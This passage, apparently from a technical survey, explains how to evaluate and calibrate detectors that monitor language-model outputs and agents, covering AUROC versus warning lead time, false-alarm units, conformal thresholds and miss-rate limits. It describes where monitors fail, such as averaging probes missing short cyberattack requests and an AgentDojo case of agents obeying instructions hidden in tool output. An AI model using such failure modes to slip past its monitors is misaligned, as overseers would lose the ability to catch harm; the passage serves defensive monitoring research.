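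| Mistral | random alarms | 0.9026 | 35% | 17% | −1,254 |
| | length rule | 0.9995 | 100% | 0% | −3,688 |
| | frozen probe | 0.9916 | 99% | 26% | −108 |

The length rule has a higher AUROC than the probe on Llama and Mistral, and the probe is only 0.0004 ahead on Apertus. The two detectors also have almost identical catch rates at a 5% budget. They differ clearly only in the timing columns.

De Negri and colleagues then built detectors that differ only in timing. They changed the scores of a frozen probe on Apertus (AUROC 0.9998) in two ways. In one version, they shuffled the scores within each response, which scattered the high scores from the loop over the whole text. In the other, they kept the highest score in each response and set the rest to the minimum. Neither change affects the highest score of any response, so the AUROC, threshold, catch rate and false-positive rate stay the same.

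| Scores (1% budget) | First alarms before the onset | Median lead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | −124 |
| Shuffled | 96% | +816 |
| Highest score only | 1% | −2,694 |

The shuffled version could never run in practice, since it moves scores from inside the loop to positions before the model has written the loop. But the experiment shows more firmly than any comparison of real probes could that a detector with an AUROC of 0.9998 may warn before nearly every failure or before almost none.

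AUROC also stays the same when the operator changes the threshold, but the lead time can change sign. For the same frozen probes as in the first table, the share of first alarms before the onset and the median lead vary with the budget as follows.

| Budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43%, −38 tokens | 18%, −250 tokens | 8%, −300 tokens |
| 5% | 66%, +172 tokens | 59%, +137 tokens | 26%, −108 tokens |
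| 10% | 75%, +253 tokens | 72%, +368 tokens | 38%, −57 tokens |

With a strict budget, none of the three probes usually warns in advance.

### Choosing between probes

Developers often train many probes and keep the one with the best AUROC. To test this practice, De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 differently trained probes for Apertus and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The AUROC ranking on validation data agreed fairly well with the AUROC ranking on test data (0.79), so it was not just noise. But it agreed only weakly with the test ranking by warning coverage (0.33), with about one pair in three in the opposite order. Ranking by warning coverage on validation data predicted that test ranking almost perfectly (0.94).

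The differences in AUROC were also tiny. Among probes reading layer 15, about halfway through the model, the one with the most warning coverage ranked 14th of 27 by AUROC, only 0.0003 below the top probe. The top probe flagged less than a third as many of the tokens just before the onset. But most of that gap in coverage comes from a single probe of a different type. Among the frozen probes alone, the highest coverage was only 1.2 times that of the probe with the highest AUROC.

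The adapted probe is a different type. It adds small trainable components, called low-rank adapters, to the layers below the probe, which change the activations so that warning signs are easier to detect. The operator has to run those layers a second time, because the model that writes the response must stay unchanged. On Apertus, adaptation at the same layer raised warning coverage from 19% to 52%, but the share of first alarms before the onset only rose from 66% to 70%. Most of the extra flags fell in responses that the frozen probe had already flagged in time. The adapted probe also flagged 35% of the tokens before the warning window, up from 6%. That could mean that it detects very early that a response will become harmful, or that it flags long responses too readily.

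Warning coverage can also be misleading. One of the untrained rules measures how many recent tokens repeat earlier ones. On Apertus it covered 23% of the warning window, more than the frozen probe, but only 27% of its first alarms came before the onset, compared with 25% for random alarms. The rule flags responses that are repetitive throughout. The weak agreement between AUROC and warning coverage is therefore weaker evidence against AUROC than the shuffling experiment, because a probe with high coverage does not necessarily give more warnings.

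At a 5% false-positive budget, requiring several flags in a row raised coverage without producing earlier alarms. Longer streaks are rarer in healthy responses, which allows a lower threshold within the same budget, and the lower threshold flags more tokens everywhere. On Mistral, requiring 64 consecutive flags raised the frozen probe's warning coverage from 3% to 41%, but the median first alarm moved from 108 to 114 tokens after the onset because the alarm is raised only once the streak is complete.

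### New kinds of prompts and wrong onsets

The separate test used programming competitions and medical reasoning, neither of which the probes had seen in training. The frozen probes' AUROC was higher there than in the main test, rising from 0.9986 to 1.0000 on Llama and from 0.9916 to 0.9989 on Mistral. But the share of first alarms that came before the onset fell from 59% to 20% on Llama, from 26% to 12% on Mistral, and from 66% to 46% on Apertus. The median first alarm came after the onset on all three models.

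The warning signs may still have been present despite the fall. The thresholds were set on the familiar prompts and were very strict for the new ones. On Llama, the false-positive rate dropped from 5.4% to 0.3%. The shares of early alarms are close to those in the main test at a 1% false-positive budget (18% on Llama, 8% on Mistral and 43% on Apertus). Resetting the threshold for the new prompts might recover much of the loss, but an operator would first need healthy responses to prompts of that kind.

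Averages can also hide large differences between subjects. One of the adapted probes on Llama gave its first alarm before the onset in 53% of the loops it caught in this test, but the figure was 95% in programming and 2% in medicine. The AUROC over both subjects was 0.9999.

The judge's worst errors on Apertus, mostly onsets placed 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, also affected the measured lead time. On the unfamiliar prompts, the frozen probe's median first alarm came 68 tokens before the onset with the judge's labels, but 33 tokens after it with the reviewers' labels. This test had only about two dozen looping responses, and the reviewers' corrections also changed which ones counted as loops, so a few cases were enough to reverse the result. In the main test, which had 116 loops, the same corrections only shortened the median lead from 190 tokens to 172. AUROC hardly changed in either test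 because it does not use the onset.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital system, shows how much this can matter. It reads a patient's electronic record and produces a new risk score every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The study gave each stay its highest score, as in the usual test of a language-model detector, but calculated the results for three different cut-off times. Precision is the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis.

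| Scores included | AUROC | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance in the last row, which is the one that matters to clinicians. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant test before the patient met the formal criteria. The model uses antibiotics as an input, and Kamran and colleagues suggest that much of its apparent performance reflected what clinicians had already noticed.

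Other explanations probably account for part of the fall. Records contain less information early in a stay. The median record held 22 orders when clinicians first acted and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues checked this effect with a simple model that does not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the same interval, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so over half of the Epic model's drop might have happened without reliance on doctors' behaviour. The length of the records may also have contributed, since patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours and the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. But the corrections that Do and colleagues found for this were far smaller than the fall from 0.87 to 0.62. Whatever the causes, the model gave doctors at this hospital no useful early warning, and the AUROC of 0.87 did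 not show this.

Epic has since released a new version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four American health systems, including Michigan's. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for scores from before the patient met the criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. The small difference is good evidence that the new model does more than detect sepsis that clinicians have already recognised. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

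### Where AUROC is still useful

AUROC is a sound measure for jobs where timing does not matter, such as searching stored conversations for harmful responses. Unlike accuracy and precision, it does not change with the base rate, the share of runs that are harmful. Do and colleagues chose it for this reason, because sepsis was nearly twice as common in their Berlin data as in the American data. During development, developers can use it to quickly discard detectors whose scores contain almost no information, provided that the harmful and benign runs are of similar length.

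AUROC can measure early warning if testers calculate it only from the text before the onset, as Kamran and colleagues did with patient records. The benign responses then need a comparable stopping point. In a study of sepsis, Do and colleagues at first compared predictions made six hours before onset with predictions made six hours before the end of the other patients' records. Many of those other patients were plainly stable and about to leave intensive care. When the comparison was instead matched by time since admission, the AUROC fell by 0.14 on the American data. For a language model, the equivalent mistake would be to compare the text just before a harmful passage with the end of benign responses. A fairer test would cut each benign response at the same token position as the onset in a harmful one, ideally a response to the same prompt.

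## Counting false alarms and setting the threshold

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless units that a detector flags, where a unit may be a token, a response, a conversation or an agent's whole task. The rate can vary greatly with the unit. Itkin's detectors, set to a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, would have raised about one false alarm in every clean response. An operator therefore has to choose the unit before setting an acceptable false-alarm rate.

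### The unit of a false alarm

The best unit for counting false alarms is usually whatever a false alarm disrupts. If an alarm cuts off a response, the operator should count responses. If it sends a conversation to a reviewer, the operator should count conversations, because the reviewer reads each one once however many alarms it contains. For agents, the unit is usually the task, because one alarm can halt the whole task.

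Testers often score smaller pieces, such as the single steps of a task. Suppose a detector checks a benign task $n$ times, and each check has a probability $p$ of raising a false alarm. If the checks are independent, all of them stay silent with probability $(1-p)^n$. As with random alarms on the tokens of a response, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

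Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates this for a rate of 5% per check.

| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

The checks are rarely independent. The steps of a task share a subject and much of their text, so a detector that raises a false alarm at one step is likely to raise another at the next. Whatever the dependence, the false-alarm rate per task lies between $p$ and $np$ (capped at 100%). It equals $p$ if either all the checks in a task fire or none do, and $np$ if no task gets more than one false alarm. With ten checks at 5% each, the rate per task could be anything from 5% to 50%.

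Suppose 10% of benign tasks concern computer security, and each check fires wrongly 41% of the time on these tasks and 1% of the time on the rest, an average of 5%. Over ten checks, 99.5% of the security tasks get a false alarm, compared with 9.6% of the others. The overall rate is 18.6%, less than half of what it would be if every check had an independent 5% chance of firing wrongly, but security engineers could not use the system.

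Dividing a task's false-alarm budget by the number of checks keeps the task within budget, however the checks depend on each other. With ten checks and a 5% budget, each check is allowed 0.5%. This is much stricter than necessary when false alarms cluster in the same tasks. It is better to score each benign task by its highest check score and count the tasks that reach the threshold, which also requires no assumption about dependence.

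The benign runs must also be as long as those in real use. *gridcp* (2026), which sets thresholds from the highest scores in simulated data streams, warns that the resulting false-alarm rate holds only for streams of the length used in calibration. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini. These probes monitor inputs, but false alarms accumulate in the same way. The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts and later tested benign coding requests padded with source code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. One probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 1.12% of the short benign prompts and 82.14% of the long ones. A probe that averages over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of the long benign prompts but missed 99% of the long attacks,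 because a short harmful request barely changes the average.

### Ordinary traffic and difficult cases

The false-positive rate also depends on which benign runs the testers choose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the classifiers Kramár and colleagues used, flagged 0.3% of ordinary benign prompts. It flagged 14.09% of benign cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous breach worked, and 19.67% of longer benign conversations about security.

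The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is the rate an operator will see in use. Difficult cases, such as the paired responses that Lenin and colleagues built, show whether the detector responds to harm or merely to the subject. A combined rate depends on the proportion of each. With equal numbers of ordinary prompts and cybersecurity questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have a false-positive rate of about 7.2%. If such questions made up 1% of traffic, the rate would be 0.44%, and they would cause about a third of the false alarms. Testers should report both rates and set the threshold on runs that resemble real traffic, unless the operator has a separate budget for the difficult cases.

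Benign runs that resemble real traffic are hard to collect, because someone has to confirm that they are benign. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for phishing filters. Confirmed legitimate emails come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' reports, and none of these provides a random sample. If an older filter did the clearing, the sample will lack the legitimate emails that it flagged. A threshold set on the remaining emails will probably be too low, and the new filter will raise more false alarms than planned.

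### Harmful runs labelled benign

Large collections of supposedly benign runs usually contain some harmful ones, and flagging these makes a detector's false-positive rate look too high. A few such labelling errors hardly matter when the limit is 5%, but they can determine whether a detector meets a limit of 0.1%. Suppose 20 of 10,000 "benign" runs are harmful, and a perfect detector gives those 20 the highest scores. If it flags only these, its false-positive rate will appear to be 0.2%. To meet the 0.1% limit, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the detector missed at least half of them, which would lower the catch rate.

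*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports two anomalies in a sample of eight records from the benign class of a prompt-injection dataset. One was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system. The detector flagged it, but because the record was labelled benign, this correct alarm counted as a false positive. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) describes a manual check of 30 apparent false positives from a system that finds reportable cancer cases. Nine clearly contained reportable findings. Both samples are too small to estimate an error rate, but they give reason to distrust a claim that a detector reached, or failed to reach, a very low false-positive rate until someone has read the flagged runs.

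Testers can reduce the problem by reading the highest-scoring benign runs before they set the threshold. The readers should not know the scores and should also read some low-scoring runs. Correcting labels only where the detector seems wrong will make it look better than it is.

### From a budget to a threshold

An operator can then set the threshold in five steps.

1. Fix the unit and the false-alarm budget.
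2. Finish training the detector and choose its alarm rule, such as one flag or two in a row.
3. Run it on benign runs that played no part in its development, called the calibration runs, and record the highest score in each.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps the alarms on these runs within the budget.
5. Freeze the detector and threshold, then test them once on new harmful and benign runs.

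If the alarm rule requires two flags in a row, the tester should take the lower score in each pair of neighbouring positions and, in the third step, record the highest of these instead of the run's highest score. That value is the highest threshold at which the run still raises an alarm.

As in PREWARN, the fourth step takes the lowest threshold, because a higher one can only reduce catches or delay alarms. The fifth step uses a single test because a team that adjusts the threshold after seeing the results has used the test runs for calibration, and needs new runs to measure the false-positive rate. A new version of the detector needs a new threshold, even if the change seems minor.

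### Conformal risk control

Letting exactly 5% of the calibration runs raise an alarm is slightly too generous, because the operator has fitted the threshold to those same runs. Conformal risk control corrects this by adding one imaginary run that always raises an alarm. If $k$ of $n$ benign calibration runs raise an alarm, the threshold is acceptable for a budget $\alpha$ when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

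With 199 benign runs and a budget of 5%, $k+1$ can be at most 10, so the operator may accept up to 9 alarms.

The reason is that the next benign run from real use, when added to the 199, is equally likely to have any rank by score from 1st to 200th. This assumes that all 200 runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The threshold lies just above the tenth-highest calibration score, so the new run can raise an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores, and ties can only make false alarms rarer.

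*CARE* (2026) uses this rule to limit errors in medical summaries. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) describes a detector for groups of agents that jointly probe a network, and applies an equivalent rule to the highest scores of 299 benign streams of web requests. Its 1% target permits two alarms, since $3/300 = 1\%$.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Some sets contain unusually low scores and lead to a threshold that is too low. In the example with 199 runs, the true false-positive rate would exceed 5% for about 46% of calibration sets, assuming no ties. The excess is usually small, because the true rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. But an operator who calibrates once will use the same threshold for months, and the guarantee doesn't limit the false-positive rate of that particular threshold.

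Tied scores can cause larger errors. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to estimate the probability that each email in a large collection was phishing, it gave only 11 different answers, so many emails had the same score. For a target false-positive rate of 1%, a threshold chosen on validation data flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. A conformal threshold, chosen on 2,000 other legitimate emails, flagged 0.8%, but the catch rate for phishing and spam together fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

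The conformal correction alone cannot explain that difference, since with 2,000 emails it only reduces the permitted alarms from 20 to 19. Ties probably explain it, because moving the threshold past a shared score changes whether every email with that score is flagged. BERT, an older language model that the researchers trained for the task, produced 1,176 different scores, and its two thresholds flagged 0.8% and 0.6% of legitimate emails. GPT-4o produced only 10 different scores, and its conformal threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails but caught only 56.4% of unwanted ones. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomly varied answers for each email, they got 105 different scores and a catch rate of 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Anyone using a language model as a detector should therefore check how many different scores it produces.

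### Higher confidence and the minimum number of benign runs

A stricter method limits how often an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold whose true false-positive rate exceeds the budget. The operator might set this limit at 5% of calibration sets, which is usually called 95% confidence.

If the true false-positive rate were exactly 5%, the chance of four or fewer alarms in the 199 benign runs would be 2.7%, and the chance of five or fewer would be 6.4%. Only the first is below 5%, so the operator can accept at most four alarms instead of nine. This requires a higher threshold, so the detector will usually catch fewer harmful runs.

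With too few benign runs, even zero alarms is not enough evidence. A detector with a true rate of $\alpha$ stays silent on all of $m$ independent benign runs with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, which gives

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For small budgets this is about $3/\alpha$. Conformal risk control needs only $1/\alpha - 1$ runs, because it offers a weaker guarantee.

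| Budget | Minimum for conformal risk control | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are the smallest numbers that permit any threshold, and at the minimum the threshold has to lie above every benign score. A single benign run with an unusually high score can raise it so far that the detector catches almost nothing. More runs also make the false-positive rate more stable. For BERT with a 1% target, Bista and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 0.6% with both 100 and 1,000 calibration emails, but the standard deviation between calibration sets fell from 0.6 percentage points to 0.2. They recommend using at least 1,000.

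The runs must be independent, so ten responses to the same prompt do not count as ten runs. An operator who cannot collect enough benign runs can fit a curve to the highest benign scores and extrapolate to set the threshold. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tried this on general anomaly-detection data. With a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the actual rates were between 0.01% and 0.16% on four simpler datasets but exceeded the target on the most complex ones. Activations and text are also complex, and an operator with too few benign runs to set the threshold directly also has too few to check the curve.

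### Tests on mathematics and harmful content

Schirmer and colleagues compared both kinds of calibrated threshold with a more elaborate method called e-valuator. In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved problems step by step, and a separate verifier scored each step. Claude solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 26%. A solution counted as one false alarm if it triggered any alarm but had the right final answer.

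E-valuator trains a classifier for each step to estimate whether the scores so far look more like those of a wrong solution or a right one. It raises an alarm once the evidence for a wrong solution reaches a threshold. One version sets the threshold using a theorem, while the other calibrates it on correct solutions.

The two simple thresholds met their guarantees on both models. The theorem-based version of e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral, possibly because the theorem assumes exact probabilities and the classifiers only estimate them. The high-confidence threshold had about the same catch rate as the calibrated e-valuator, and the conformal threshold caught somewhat more than the high-confidence one. The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solutions they caught, but this delay does not show whether an alarm came before the first mistake.

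For harmful content, the researchers used two datasets. They paired FineHarm with the monitor by Li and colleagues. The other dataset contained conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, scored these after each turn. False alarms stayed within the target on both datasets. The catch rate was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the conversations.

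Li and colleagues had trained their monitor on other examples from FineHarm, whereas Llama Guard was not built for unfinished conversations. Calibration limited false alarms for both detectors, but it could not make up for a weaker one. The simple threshold fired earlier on both datasets, but it was not always the best choice, because the calibrated e-valuator caught the most harmful conversations.

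### Gao's audit

In the tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the calibration and test data came from the same source. Gao examined four settings in which detectors read a model's activations, and found several ways a good detector can fail to provide a usable alarm. Gao asks developers to decide eight things before testing, which form an "Operational Validity Contract". The right-hand column gives the choices for AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent encounters malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output.

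| Field | What the developer fixes | Choice for AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the event to predict | the agent carries out the hidden instruction |
| Observability | the information open to a detector without activations | everything visible up to the tool's output |
| Identity | what must not appear in both training and test data | the user's task |
| Timing | when the detector reads the model | the agent's next request after the tool's output |
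| Unit | what counts as one case | ten attempts at the same task |
| Comparator | the rival detector | a text classifier helped by a larger model's forecasts |
| Calibration | the data and rule for the threshold | separate cases, 95% confidence |
| Cost | computing, review and intervention | mostly unmeasured |

Models Under Pressure tests whether a detector can recognise high-stakes prompts. In LASR, the detector predicts whether a model will refuse a request, and in ST-WebAgentBench it predicts whether a web agent will fail at its task. These other settings don't measure warnings before harmful text, but they raise the same calibration problems. The next table gives the results for detectors that combine activations with text. Each pair of percentages is the false-positive rate followed by the catch rate on the test data.

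| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0.0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

On Models Under Pressure, the detector had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64.2% of harmful cases, partly because the calibration set was small. With 69 benign prompts, a 5% budget at 95% confidence permits no false alarms on them, so the threshold had to be set at the highest benign score, and the false-positive rate on the test data was far below the budget. The lower threshold for the 10% budget caught 74.2% with a false-positive rate of 2.3%. A larger calibration set might therefore have allowed a catch rate of at least 74% within the 5% budget. The shortage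 of calibration data explains less on LASR, which had 372 benign units. Gao had required a catch rate of at least 80% at both budgets, and no detector achieved it.

On AgentDojo, a detector that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget. The AUROC compares single attempts, but the budget counts whole cases, so the threshold has to stay above the highest-scoring of up to ten safe attempts in almost every calibration case.

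The 10% budget had the opposite problem, because both detectors exceeded it on the test data. The main activation detector raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases with a safe attempt, and the combined detector in 20.0%. The calibration data had given a 95% confidence upper bound of 8.9% for the activation detector. Gao calculates that a test rate this high would occur only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so they almost certainly did not. Freezing the threshold and requiring high confidence did not protect against this difference in distribution.

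The AgentDojo numbers are limited evidence. Most agents do not attempt every task ten times, and a case with both safe and unsafe attempts counts as both benign and harmful. When only the first attempt was counted, the text-based detector caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 over ten attempts. Gao also set a minimum of 40 harmful cases in advance and labels the test, which had 38, as having insufficient support. However, the excess of false alarms does not depend on the two missing cases.

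An average over all cases can also hide a concentration of false alarms in one type of task. At the 5% budget, both of the text-based detector's false alarms came in tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where its false-positive rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. With so few cases this could be chance, but an operator with many Slack users would want to test the detector separately on Slack tasks.

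ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent benign units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-positive budget and the 59 needed for 5%. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the detector never fired. Reporting this as a 0% false-positive rate would be accurate but very misleading.

### Fixing the miss rate instead

A false-alarm budget makes sense when false alarms would lead an operator to switch the detector off. When missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, the operator can instead cap the share of harmful runs that get no alarm, then minimise false alarms. De Negri and colleagues suggest this for harmful content. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, arguing that a missed attack can expose a whole system, while a wrongly blocked request mainly makes the system less convenient to use.

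Their guard is a general language model that answers only "block" or "allow", so it has no threshold to adjust. Instead, they generate different instructions for the guard, keep those whose missed-attack rate is, with high confidence, below the limit, and choose the one that lets through the most benign requests.

Testing many candidates on the same data raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. In one of their methods, Jawad and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of error equally among the candidates. With 20 candidates and an overall chance of 5%, each gets 0.25%. The minimum number of harmful examples needed for a 5% miss limit then rises from 59 to 117. The same correction applies when calibrating 20 detectors for false alarms and picking the best.

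The same calibration methods can limit misses, except that the operator scores harmful runs and chooses the highest threshold that keeps misses within the limit. For early warning, a late alarm should count as a miss. If the required lead is 20 tokens, a harmful run is missed unless its first alarm comes at least 20 tokens before the onset. Raising the threshold never reduces the number of these misses, so the same search works.

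A strict limit on missed cases can cause many false alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set limits on missed fires in images and measured the resulting false alarms. With a 5% limit, false alarms occurred on 1.2% to 3.0% of images without fire. With a 1% limit, the worst alarm rule produced false alarms on 19.1% of these images for one detector and 21.9% for the other. That rule ignores small objects, and some of the hardest images contain only a distant fire or a thin plume of smoke, so the threshold had to fall almost to zero to meet the limit. A few subtle cases of harmful text could similarly force a text detector's threshold down and increase its false alarms.

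Schirmer and colleagues also found that a low limit on missed mistakes led to many false alarms in mathematics, and to more with Claude's solutions than with Mistral's. They link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. The false-alarm rate is measured only on correct solutions, so having more of them cannot directly raise it. But Claude makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less data for calibration and leads to a more cautious threshold. Claude's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

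The greatest weakness of a miss limit is that it depends on future harmful runs resembling past ones. Attackers can change their methods to avoid a detector, so a guarantee that at most 5% of last year's attacks get through could quickly become worthless. Most ordinary users have no reason to change their behavior, and benign runs are also easier to collect than harmful ones. For a detector that faces deliberate attacks, a false-alarm budget is therefore more dependable, provided that testers keep measuring the catch rate on new attacks. A miss limit suits accidental failures better when they stay much the same over time. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), for instance, sets the threshold from a target catch rate and reports the lead time and the number of false alarms per weather station per day.

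A third approach gives each error a cost and minimises the total. Kramár and colleagues used a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on difficult benign prompts. They chose the threshold on ordinary prompts and attacks alone, so in effect they minimised

$$50 \times \text{FPR} + 5 \times \text{miss rate}.$$

Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each additional percentage point of false positives adds more than ten points of catch rate. The weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare, so a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a missed attack counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm. This ratio depends on the base rate of attacks, which operators seldom know accurately. The rule also sets no upper limit on either error.

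An operator can also use several thresholds. Bista and colleagues propose three for email. At most 10% of legitimate emails should reach the first, which sends an email to an analyst, at most 1% the second, which sends it to a specialist, and at most 0.5% the third, which blocks it automatically. A language-model operator could likewise run a second automatic check at a low threshold and stop the response only at a high one. Each threshold needs its own false-positive limit and enough benign runs to support it. For 95% confidence, that means at least 29 runs for a 10% limit, 299 for 1% and 598 for 0.5%.

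## What earlier warning costs in false alarms and missed cases

A false-alarm budget limits how many benign runs a detector may interrupt, but it does not determine how early the correct alarms come. False alarms and lead time are still linked, because a detector that fires earlier has less of the run to base its decision on.

### Why some early alarms have to be wrong

Suppose a response begins, "There are several ways to get into a locked car without the key." The model may go on to recommend a locksmith or explain how thieves break in. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same opening can lead to a harmful ending one time and a benign one another time. If 30% of the endings are harmful, 70% of the alarms at this point will be false, however good the detector is. A detector that reads the model's activations has the same limit, because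 activations cannot contain random choices that the software has not yet made.

The most that a detector could learn from a prefix is the true probability that the run will turn harmful:

$$v_t = P(\text{harmful run} \mid \text{prefix up to token } t).$$

A detector that reported $v_t$ would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that of all the prefixes it scored at 30%, 30% would turn out harmful. Suppose it flags $F$ out of $N$ runs, $H$ of the $N$ runs are harmful, and the average score of the flagged runs is $\bar v$. Its expected results are then

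$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{F\,\bar v}{H}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{F\,(1-\bar v)}{N-H}.$$

The false-positive rate is zero only if every flagged run is certain to turn harmful, and few runs are that certain early on.

In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 runs are harmful, and the harm always begins at token 200. The operator can act on the detector's score at token 50 or wait until token 150.

| | Alarm at token 50 | Alarm at token 150 |
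|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged | 100 | 35 |
| Harmful runs among them | 30 | 28 |
| Benign runs among them | 70 | 7 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 7.3% | 0.73% |
| Lead | 150 tokens | 50 tokens |

Token 50 is better on both catch rate and lead time, but its two extra catches and 100 extra tokens of warning come with 63 more false alarms.

At the same false-positive rate, the earlier alarm catches far fewer harmful runs. If the 100 runs flagged at token 50 all have a score of 30%, the operator can reduce false alarms only by ignoring some of them at random. Acting on 10 would give about 7 false alarms, as many as at token 150, but would catch only about 3 harmful runs instead of 28. Warning 100 tokens earlier therefore cuts the catch rate from 70% to 7.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.73%.

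The early alarm may still be better for an operator who needs a lead of 100 tokens, because the catch rate at that lead is zero if the alarm comes at token 150. For an operator who can act within 20 tokens, the later alarm is clearly better unless false alarms do almost no harm.

Waiting helps because the text between tokens 50 and 150 resolves most of the doubtful cases. Suppose that by token 150, 65 of the 70 benign runs flagged at token 50 look harmless, as do 5 of the 30 harmful ones, while 3 harmful runs and 2 benign ones look suspicious for the first time. A detector that can fire at either position catches 33 harmful runs, or 82.5%, but it also raises 72 false alarms, because the operator cannot take back an alarm from token 50 when the run later proves harmless. In this example, requiring a score of at least 50% at every position would prevent the early false alarms, since no run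 scores that high at token 50.

Any one detector trades accuracy for earlier warning, but a better detector can be both earlier and more accurate. Any detector has room to improve unless it already outputs $v_t$.

### Training a guard to forecast

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard model called StreamGuard to estimate this probability. For each training prefix, they had four language models write four continuations each, and a Qwen3Guard model scored the 16 results for harm. The training target is the average score,

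$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} o_m,$$

where $o_m$, between 0 and 1, is the score of the $m$-th continuation.

A simpler method would label every prefix of a harmful response as harmful, but the guard would then learn to flag openings such as "The", which begin harmless responses just as often. The averaged target gives "The" a low score because most of its continuations are harmless. It gives "To build a bomb, first you must" a high score, although that prefix contains no instructions yet. Qwen Team also sampled continuations, but used them to find a single point where the response becomes harmful and labelled everything before it safe.

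The estimate depends on which models write the continuations. The four models came from the Llama and Qwen families, and the model an operator monitors may be more or less likely to turn harmful from the same prefix. When one small Llama model wrote all the continuations, the finished guard raised its alarm on time for 93.8% of unsafe responses and had a false-positive rate of 5.2%. With a small Qwen model, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%.

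Kavumba and colleagues tested timing on the 813 ordinary unsafe responses that Qwen Team had annotated. The largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen Team's own streaming guard of the same size flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. The timing test contains no safe responses, so the false-positive rates, 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for the Qwen guard, come from a different dataset, XSTest-Resp. The harmless responses in that dataset share much of their vocabulary with dangerous requests, so both guards would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic.

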